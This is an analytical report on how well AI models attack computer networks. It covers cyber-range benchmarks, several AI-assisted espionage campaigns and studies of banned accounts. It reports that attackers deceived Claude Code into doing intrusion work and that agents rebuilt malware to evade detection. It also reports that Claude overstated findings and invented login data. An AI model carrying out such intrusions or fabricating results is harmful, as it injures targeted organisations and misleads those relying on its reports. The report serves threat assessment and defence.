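A puzzle can show that a model has a particular skill, but the solver knows from the start that there is a weakness to find. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, call this a "presumption of guilt". In a real network, an intruder doesn't know which machines are vulnerable, or whether any are.

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can plan, persist and combine many technical skills over a long task. The range that AISI has reported on most, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI gives the agent an objective and a place on the network, then counts how many steps it completes. When an agent stalls, however, the score doesn't show whether the next step was too hard or the agent had lost track of the task.

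Few tests include a defender who notices the intruder and responds, though some include software that blocks attacks automatically. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes ranges in which an AI defender works at the same time as the AI attacker. Only a test of this kind can show how an AI attacker performs against an opponent that reacts, as the security team of a well-run organisation would.

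### From PACEbench to complete network takeovers

Liu and colleagues published PACEbench in October 2025. They gave seven models 17 tasks with a single vulnerable machine, seven with groups of machines that could include safe ones, and five in which the agent had to break into one machine to reach the next. Another three put the vulnerable machine behind a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests to a website. Each model had five attempts at every task, and one success was enough. The overall score was a weighted average:

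*score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D*

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest reported score, 0.241 out of 1. Its success rate was 41% on single machines, about 26% on groups and 27% on chains. None of the seven models got past a firewall.

Liu and colleagues also had pass rates for human practitioners on the single machines, ranging from 30% to 86%. The models mostly succeeded where people found the task easy.

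Liu and colleagues concluded that current models did not yet pose a general threat, but they didn't test the strongest models of the time. For example, they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5. The published scores also seem to contain a mistake. GPT-5-mini's results in the four categories work out at 0.244 overall, not the 0.185 in the paper, so it may have matched Claude.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises findings from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which by March 2026 was reporting rapid improvement by AI models on a simulated attack against a company. In 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model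 completed the whole attack. The models were weak at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They also tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, a later version succeeded in six of ten and also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on AISI's update.

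| Model | Results reported | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
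| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The July results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They tested it days before its planned open-weight release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it well behind the leading American models. In a separate test of 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

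Its one complete run therefore matters more than its average. It showed that an open-weight model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once given access. In separate tests published that month, AISI found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months.

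Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI put the cost of a full-length range run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic claimed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. On this index, the later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

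Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, the task of turning a known weakness into a working attack. Finding weaknesses is closer to what an intruder does when studying a target's systems, and Epoch AI found the evidence of a leap in this skill much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

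The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Even that could save people a lot of work, since someone has to check each result.

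### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, a plausible target for a state-sponsored group. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate route for the agent to find. It also had automated security controls.

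On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, solved it in 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, people spent those months building the test. The five months therefore aren't a human benchmark like the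 20 hours for The Last Ones.

AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before. It said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can qualify is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

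A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI said they effectively began with an intruder's foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less dramatic. It reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and AISI's models had a head start.

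The NCSC responded to AISI's results on the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main judgements. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of government security standards, but it did not regard the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It expected open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. That is broadly consistent with the lag AISI measured in July, although open-weight developers may take longer to match such a large jump.

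### Does any test score reconnaissance?

None of these tests scores reconnaissance separately. AISI describes The Last Ones as running from "initial reconnaissance" to full takeover, but the agent starts with access to the network, so it is doing discovery rather than reconnaissance.

PACEbench comes closest to testing reconnaissance, because the agent must work out which machines in a group are vulnerable. Its scores still combine finding a weakness with exploiting it, but one comparison partly separates the two. Several models could exploit a particular flaw when the vulnerable machine was the only one present, but none could when it was one of several. The added difficulty there came from having to pick out the right target. This is a single example, and the models are now old.

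Liu and colleagues also built an agent that worked in three phases: reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation. It scored 65% higher overall than an existing agent with the same underlying model. It also used tools differently, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the reconnaissance phase.

The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index don't measure reconnaissance separately. Many give the model a vulnerable target, and several add a description of the flaw. Irregular reports results by skill, but its categories are network attacks, vulnerability research and evasion, with no separate category for reconnaissance.

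Zero Energy could not have measured passive research. Its company is fictional and has no real users, and AISI gave the models no internet access, so they had no staff profiles, job adverts or supplier announcements to read. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. That should show how well agents probe a network and get in. It wouldn't show whether they can learn anything useful from public sources unless AISI also invents a public presence for the company.

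In AISI's July results, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step of the range The Last Ones with slightly less computation than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step, where it stalled. If the early steps involve more reconnaissance than the later ones, cheaper models may already be nearly as good at it as expensive ones. AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its short tasks, so this is only suggestive.

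### Why the scores may be too high or too low

The lack of defenders is probably the main reason to think that range results overstate what AI could do to a real organisation. Nobody monitors The Last Ones for attacks. According to the limitations section of AISI's paper on its ranges, quoted in a Hacker News discussion, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI installed security software but did not set it to block attacks. It counted the alerts that agents triggered but did not deduct points for them.

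Stealth matters more for a state-sponsored group that wants to remain unnoticed for months than for a criminal who needs only a few hours. Irregular's results suggest that stealth has not improved along with other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both network attacks and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the earlier model. The NCSC also thought that defenders could probably detect attacks of the kind seen in Zero Energy, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

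Tests that let an agent fail and retry without consequences also inflate success rates. Suppose, using invented odds, that an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In a cyber range, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 83%. If each failure also carries a 50% chance that the defenders notice and shut the intruder out for good, the chance of success over five attempts falls to 46%.

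Agents in ranges also know their goal and start on the right network. In The Last Ones, they have a further advantage because a complete route to the goal exists. Agents in Zero Energy did not have that advantage, but the range was still smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems. Its small size could have made the test easier, because there was less to navigate, or harder, because there were fewer possible ways in.

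Other features of the tests lower scores. AISI limits each run of The Last Ones to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Liu and colleagues stopped their agents after 80 steps on single machines and 150 on everything else. A well-funded group could let an agent run for longer, or have a skilled person step in when it got stuck. AISI describes its findings as a lower bound and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

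Results also go out of date quickly. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can reliably complete on their own was doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would have grown about sevenfold in the 14 months between PACEbench and the Zero Energy results. Every model's score of zero against PACEbench's firewalls is therefore a poor guide to current models. However, the Astra models getting through Zero Energy's automated controls doesn't prove that they could beat those firewalls.

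## What have state-sponsored groups done with AI?

Real campaigns include things most tests leave out, such as employees to study and defenders who may respond. But outsiders rarely see a whole campaign. AI companies can read what intruders asked their models to do, but may not learn what happened at the target. Security firms and governments can examine the intrusion, but must often infer what AI contributed. Attribution is also uncertain. Investigators may call a group "China-linked" because of its language, tools or choice of victims, without direct evidence that a government gave it orders.

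### AI as a research assistant

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts used by five groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly asked OpenAI's models to translate text, fix code and find public information. One North Korean group had used them to look for experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, a form of reconnaissance that a search engine also supports. Microsoft said it had not identified any significant attack that used the models.

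In November 2025, Google reported that groups from North Korea, Iran and China were trying to use AI at stages of an attack from reconnaissance to data theft. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* was more informative because, for some groups, it compared what they had researched using Google's Gemini models with whom they later attacked.

| Group | Linked to | What it researched with Gemini | What Google saw afterwards |
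|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 | No named government | Email addresses and login details for sensitive accounts | Phishing aimed at all of those accounts |
| Temp.HEX | China | Particular people, including some in Pakistan, and separatist organisations | Similar targets in Pakistan, but no direct link |
| APT42 | Iran | Official email addresses and possible business partners of its targets | No specific attack reported |
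| UNC2970 | North Korea | Defence and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and salaries | No specific attack reported |
| APT31 | China | Weaknesses in the systems of particular US targets | No specific attack reported |

The clearest link between research and attack is in UNC6418's phishing campaign, which focused on Ukraine and the defence sector, but Google did not attribute the group to a government. Temp.HEX might have chosen the same people in Pakistan without Gemini.

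APT42 also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that the person would respond to. In Czybik and colleagues' test, small open-weight models did much worse than a human at this step. Gemini is a much stronger model, but Google didn't report how many people replied to APT42.

Google Threat Intelligence Group thought AI let groups move from research to active targeting faster and on a larger scale. It published no measurements of the time saved, and it had not yet seen a government group achieve "breakthrough capabilities". It could see only part of the activity, since one group, Temp.HEX, also used other companies' AI tools.

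### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which AI carried out much of the intrusion. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The report presents this attribution as fact and gives no evidence for it.

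The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

People chose the targets and directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to examine several at once, after deceiving it about who they were and the purpose of the work. Before any break-in, Claude catalogued the systems each target exposed to the internet, studied how users logged in and looked for weaknesses. A person reviewed its findings and decided whether to go ahead. People also decided whether to use stolen logins to go further into the network and which data to take.

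According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The company based this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but didn't explain the calculation. In one example it gave, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a way in and taking a first look around inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. People account for only about 3 or 4% of the time in that example, presumably because it leaves out human tasks such as choosing targets and building the system. Neither figure measures people's share of the important decisions, since someone can determine most of what happens by spending five minutes choosing a ministry to target and five more approving the break-in.

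The report gives limited evidence about reconnaissance. It says that reconnaissance went ahead without human guidance, but its example is Claude finding services inside networks, which is discovery. All the work it describes before entry was on systems. It doesn't mention Claude researching employees or working out which organisations held useful information. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, and the group may have done that research by hand, with another company's model or not at all.

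Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time that automation had saved. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may be smaller now, since Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview suggested that the newer model raised fewer false alarms when searching for software flaws.

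Some security researchers were sceptical of the report. A common complaint was that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other organisations could have used to look for the group in their own networks or check the story. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence.

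As critics said, outsiders couldn't verify the report, and Anthropic is still the only source for the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, which it used to argue that defenders should adopt AI. But the report is no longer the only evidence for the general pattern, in which people choose targets and AI does most of the hands-on work. A year later, other companies described the same division of labour in separate campaigns.

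### A group linked to Midnight Blizzard

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a longer-running operation by a group it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for intruders whom the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's own evidence was that one operator spoke Russian and that the group's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic made this attribution more cautiously than the one for GTG-1002 and explained it more fully.

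Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations as targets across the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. They included government ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic also reports that the group scanned email and remote access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

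Unlike the account of GTG-1002, this one describes a group using AI to study both systems and people before entry. The group used AI to identify its targets' email and remote access systems, gather information from public sources and build lists of people to phish. Other automated workflows then set up the phishing campaigns, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. Anthropic says that people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind the phishing workflows. Across the report's operations as a whole, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

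The group also gathered information about people by breaking into organisations that were not its final targets. It compromised at least three companies that provide guest Wi-Fi to hotels, then combined hotel records with data stolen from guests' devices to decide whom to pursue. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. The theft is hard to place in the kill chain because it was both the end of one intrusion and reconnaissance for the next. The group could not have gathered the same information from public websites. Microsoft had described the hotel operation in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part of the account.

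In these intrusions, the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

It is harder to tell how much of this success was due to AI. Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments long before language models existed, and Anthropic doesn't compare the group's results with what it achieved without AI. The company's claim that automation made the group faster is plausible, but the report doesn't include how long reconnaissance took. Its most specific claim about speed concerns a later stage, in which AI agents modified and rebuilt the group's malicious programs after security products detected them. Anthropic suggests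 that capable groups could, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders could create them.

The group used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

### The arrival of Artex

GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 both relied on a company that could watch its customers and close their accounts. The campaigns of autumn 2026 relied much less on such companies. Many of these campaigns used Artex, an AI tool for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. A Chinese engineer released Artex in July, according to *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026), or in August, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

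Artex spread quickly. Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) connected the tool to a campaign that had stolen data from the country's financial sector. CrowdStrike didn't know who was responsible, so the campaign has not been established as state-sponsored.

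On 8 October the developer said that malicious users had abused the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. He later withdrew the public code. According to Greig, the FBI warned on 13 November that copies and modified versions were still spreading. The FBI also cited the internet-scanning company Censys, which had counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels that anyone could reach online. That count leaves out panels on private networks and doesn't show how many belonged to criminals or spies rather than people testing their own systems.

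On 21 October, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used Artex in an attack involving ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. This is the first public link between Artex and a state-backed group that Vehent mentions. The attack was a supply chain compromise, in which intruders break into a supplier to reach the organisations that depend on it. Such intruders need to study the supplier closely but may need to know much less about each customer.

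The Artex campaigns known by late October used mid-range open-weight models to carry out familiar techniques on a large scale. Vehent stresses that the campaigns needed neither the best AI models nor previously unknown software flaws. That fits Joyce's view in 2016 that persistence and focus were usually enough to get into a large network.

### More than 200 organisations in 11 days

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026) describes the best-documented Artex campaign. CrowdStrike attributed it to Vapor Panda, a China-based group it has followed since 2021. The group used Artex against more than 200 organisations over 11 days from 17 October. The activity came from a single Artex controller and reached at least 14 countries.

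According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies, and American think tanks, defence firms and semiconductor firms. In one European country, they included the presidency, the prime minister's office and several ministries. Judging by this list, the campaign looks targeted rather than opportunistic.

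CrowdStrike has unusually direct evidence of how the group worked. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the controller intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and records of what the agents did. CrowdStrike recovered some of those records. Bot Mutiny also notes that the published accounts cite no confirmation from any government or victim, so the attribution to Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's own. The company had not previously seen the group use AI tools.

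As in Anthropic's 2025 case, people picked the targets and set the goals. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a language model then decided which commands to run, while an operator gave further instructions in Chinese at decision points. The agents mostly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's limit for a whole run of The Last Ones.

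CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine organisations and remained active inside them. It also saw attempts to guess or find passwords at at least 12 others. Nine out of 200 is less than 5%, but the real success rate could be higher because CrowdStrike may not have seen every intrusion. Even nine would be a good result for a small team in 11 days, particularly as the group carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

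According to Zorz, the operator behind the intrusion at a Greek government body gave the agent a 2022 export from the organisation's mail server, which contained keys that still worked. The operator also had a key that, by the operator's account, came from an email leak in May 2024. The agent used this material quickly, but somebody had collected it years earlier, so counting only the agent's working hours would make the intrusion look much faster than it was.

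This also limits what the campaign can show about reconnaissance more generally. The 11 days cover the attacks, but the public accounts don't explain how the group compiled its target files, how long that took or whether AI helped. CrowdStrike concluded that Artex had helped a small team go after more targets, and that the group had kept its established mission of gaining access to networks.

A small team attacking 200 organisations in 11 days would have little time to study each one by hand. The group may have done the research earlier, had AI agents do it, or attacked many organisations without knowing much about them. The published evidence doesn't show which was most common.

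### What the speed figures measure

According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, Artex took "some intrusions" from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google researchers found a China-linked group had gained deep access to a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes.

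On 2 November the security company Kaspersky described a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America that used a different AI tool. Zorz reports that the intruders broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around, then did nothing for two weeks before installing an AI-directed program on the network. The program took two minutes to secure its access and examine the machine it was on, and about five hours to map the wider network. A few days later, spreading to other machines and copying a database took less than an hour. Kaspersky thought the operator spoke Chinese but didn't connect the campaign to a known group.

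| Reported by | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, example from GTG-1002 | Scanning the target | First look around inside the network | 1–4 hours of AI work |
| FBI, some Artex intrusions | "Initial targeting" | Privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Google, fastest case | Not stated in Sabin | Deep access | 15 minutes |
| Kaspersky | Installing the AI-directed program, after entry | Control of administrator accounts | 3–4 days |

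The Kaspersky figure covers no reconnaissance. The GTG-1002 figure includes active probing of the target's systems, and the FBI's probably does too. None of the figures clearly includes choosing the target or researching its staff. If "initial targeting" means the moment an operator gives Artex a name, the three hours exclude all the work that led to that name.

These are also mostly the fastest cases or selected examples, with no averages and no comparable times for the same groups without AI. The FBI's alert covers criminals as well as governments. bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), a Thai news report, does compare AI with human work. It cites CrowdStrike as saying that Vapor Panda's agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times the human pace, which implies about 40 an hour for a person. But an expert may need far fewer commands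 to get the same result, so the intrusions didn't necessarily finish 37 times sooner.

The narrower claim that AI speeds up active probing has better support. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on tracking intruders, tested Artex. He told Sabin that it looked for weaknesses in websites at a speed and scale he thought no human could match, but added that such tools still need weaknesses to find.

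According to Greig's report on the alert, the FBI also found that Artex agents could "map trust relationships between organizations" and compromise weakly protected suppliers. Knowing these relationships is useful for a targeted intrusion, and a scan alone doesn't reveal them. Greig doesn't say whether the agents learned about them before entry or from inside a network.

### Google's 2026 reports

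Google's view of AI misuse changed considerably during 2026. In February it had seen no breakthrough by government groups, but in May Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative AI. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* highlighted the interest of Chinese and North Korean state-sponsored groups in using AI to find software flaws and develop exploits for them. By September, CyberInsider reported, Google was describing criminals and state-backed hackers who built systems of agents to scan targets and steal login details. Google's fastest example, a large theft of login details that took less than six hours to build and launch, involved a financially motivated group.

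In late October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) treated highly automated intrusions as an established threat and advised organisations on protecting themselves. The 16 November edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its title that this kind of activity "crosses a significant threshold".

The November report includes an intrusion in the US aerospace sector that involved an AI hacking tool. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, also reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers used AI platforms to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. Of these uses, only posing as recruiters clearly happens before entry. The North Korean group in Google's February report was already impersonating recruiters and had used Gemini to look up jobs and salaries. But analysing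 information from one theft can also help a group choose its next target, as with the hotel records.

*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed and criminal groups were adopting teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the case that attracted the most attention as the first of its kind. If the attack was fully automated, it went a step beyond the 2025 campaign, in which people still approved each break-in. But the hackers' language doesn't show that they worked for a government, and Russian-speaking criminals are common, so the case is evidence of what AI can do in a real attack, not of what governments have done with it.

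Otto also reports Google's finding that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, even when they succeed. The FBI similarly said that Artex's many attempts set off alarms but come too fast for defenders to keep up. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was likewise much better at attacking networks than at avoiding detection. Investigators notice noisy, automated campaigns more easily, which is another reason the public record underrepresents passive research.

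### The reported CIA and FBI breaches

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers with ties to China had used Artex to breach American government networks (summarised in Constantin 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). US officials thought hackers with ties to China were "most likely" behind several recent breaches, which affected systems used by the CIA and the FBI. Some officials and experts thought they had probably also hit the Agriculture Department.

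The attribution to China became firmer over a few weeks. In November, when the Times reported that the CIA and other spy agencies had found a breach of an intelligence system, there were only early signs of Chinese involvement. SpyCloud, an American security company, later gave the newspaper research drawn from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. The evidence therefore includes this research as well as statements by unnamed officials, but the US government has not made a formal accusation.

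The evidence so far doesn't establish that the breaches were as serious as the agencies' names make them sound. The FBI system was the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the United States use, so breaching it wouldn't necessarily give access to the FBI's internal investigations. The Times noted that the significance of the breaches was unclear.

Officials said AI had probably enabled the hackers to carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Constantin writes that Artex typically bombards its targets with attacks on known flaws they haven't fixed. Such intrusions are both targeted and opportunistic, because the hackers choose the victim first but get in through whatever known weakness it has.

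Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that hackers who use this method to move fast are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. Those drawbacks matter less to a group that can attack many agencies at once and accept that some will remove it from their networks.

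## How common is this use of AI, and what has it changed?

Individual campaigns can show that a state-sponsored group has used AI, but not how many groups do so. Measuring that would require a count of all intrusions in some period and the share in which the intruders used AI, and no company or government appears to have published such figures. The available evidence is counts of banned customers, lists of groups and officials' judgements.

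### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK. The researchers summarised what each account had done and identified the techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

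| What users sought Claude's help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Users mostly wanted help preparing their tools. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move through a network. The figure for collecting data is much higher, at 55.9%, presumably because it includes people who asked for a program that would copy files from an infected computer, whether or not they ever infected one.

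Guru and colleagues conclude that intruders use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. Those early stages include writing malicious software, which ATT&CK classes as Resource Development, a separate tactic, so the conclusion isn't specific to reconnaissance. The study's text lists reconnaissance among users' activities but doesn't give its share. None of the four most common techniques was a reconnaissance technique, so no single reconnaissance technique can have appeared in more than about 55% of accounts. Reconnaissance as a whole could still have been more common than that, since different accounts may have used different techniques.

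During the year, activity shifted mostly towards work done after gaining entry to a system. Between the first and second six months, observations of "account discovery" (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%, while tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These shifts are small, but they give no sign that this group of users increasingly used AI to study people before an attack.

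In the study's most prominent result, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Because they added the ratings instead of multiplying them, a user with clear intent but no known victim could still score highly, so the score measures how worrying the activity was rather than whether an attack succeeded.

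Some of this rise is probably real, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. Better detection could explain all of it only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as likely to catch and document a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, which would be a large change in half a year. The median account also used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, so the records don't seem to have become much more detailed.

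The rise in risk may still look larger than it was. If many accounts score just below the cut-off for medium risk, a small increase in their scores can move a large share of them above it. The scoring also gives extra weight to work inside networks, so the rise in risk and the shift towards that work are partly the same finding.

The sample covers malicious users in general, and its results may not apply to state-sponsored groups. GTG-1002, the Chinese group behind the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The researchers thought the main difference was that GTG-1002 had built a system in which AI carried out many stages of an attack in sequence.

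### The NCSC's assessments

In January 2024, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, from Britain's NCSC, forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. On the British government's scale of probability, that phrase means about 95% or more. The NCSC can draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources.

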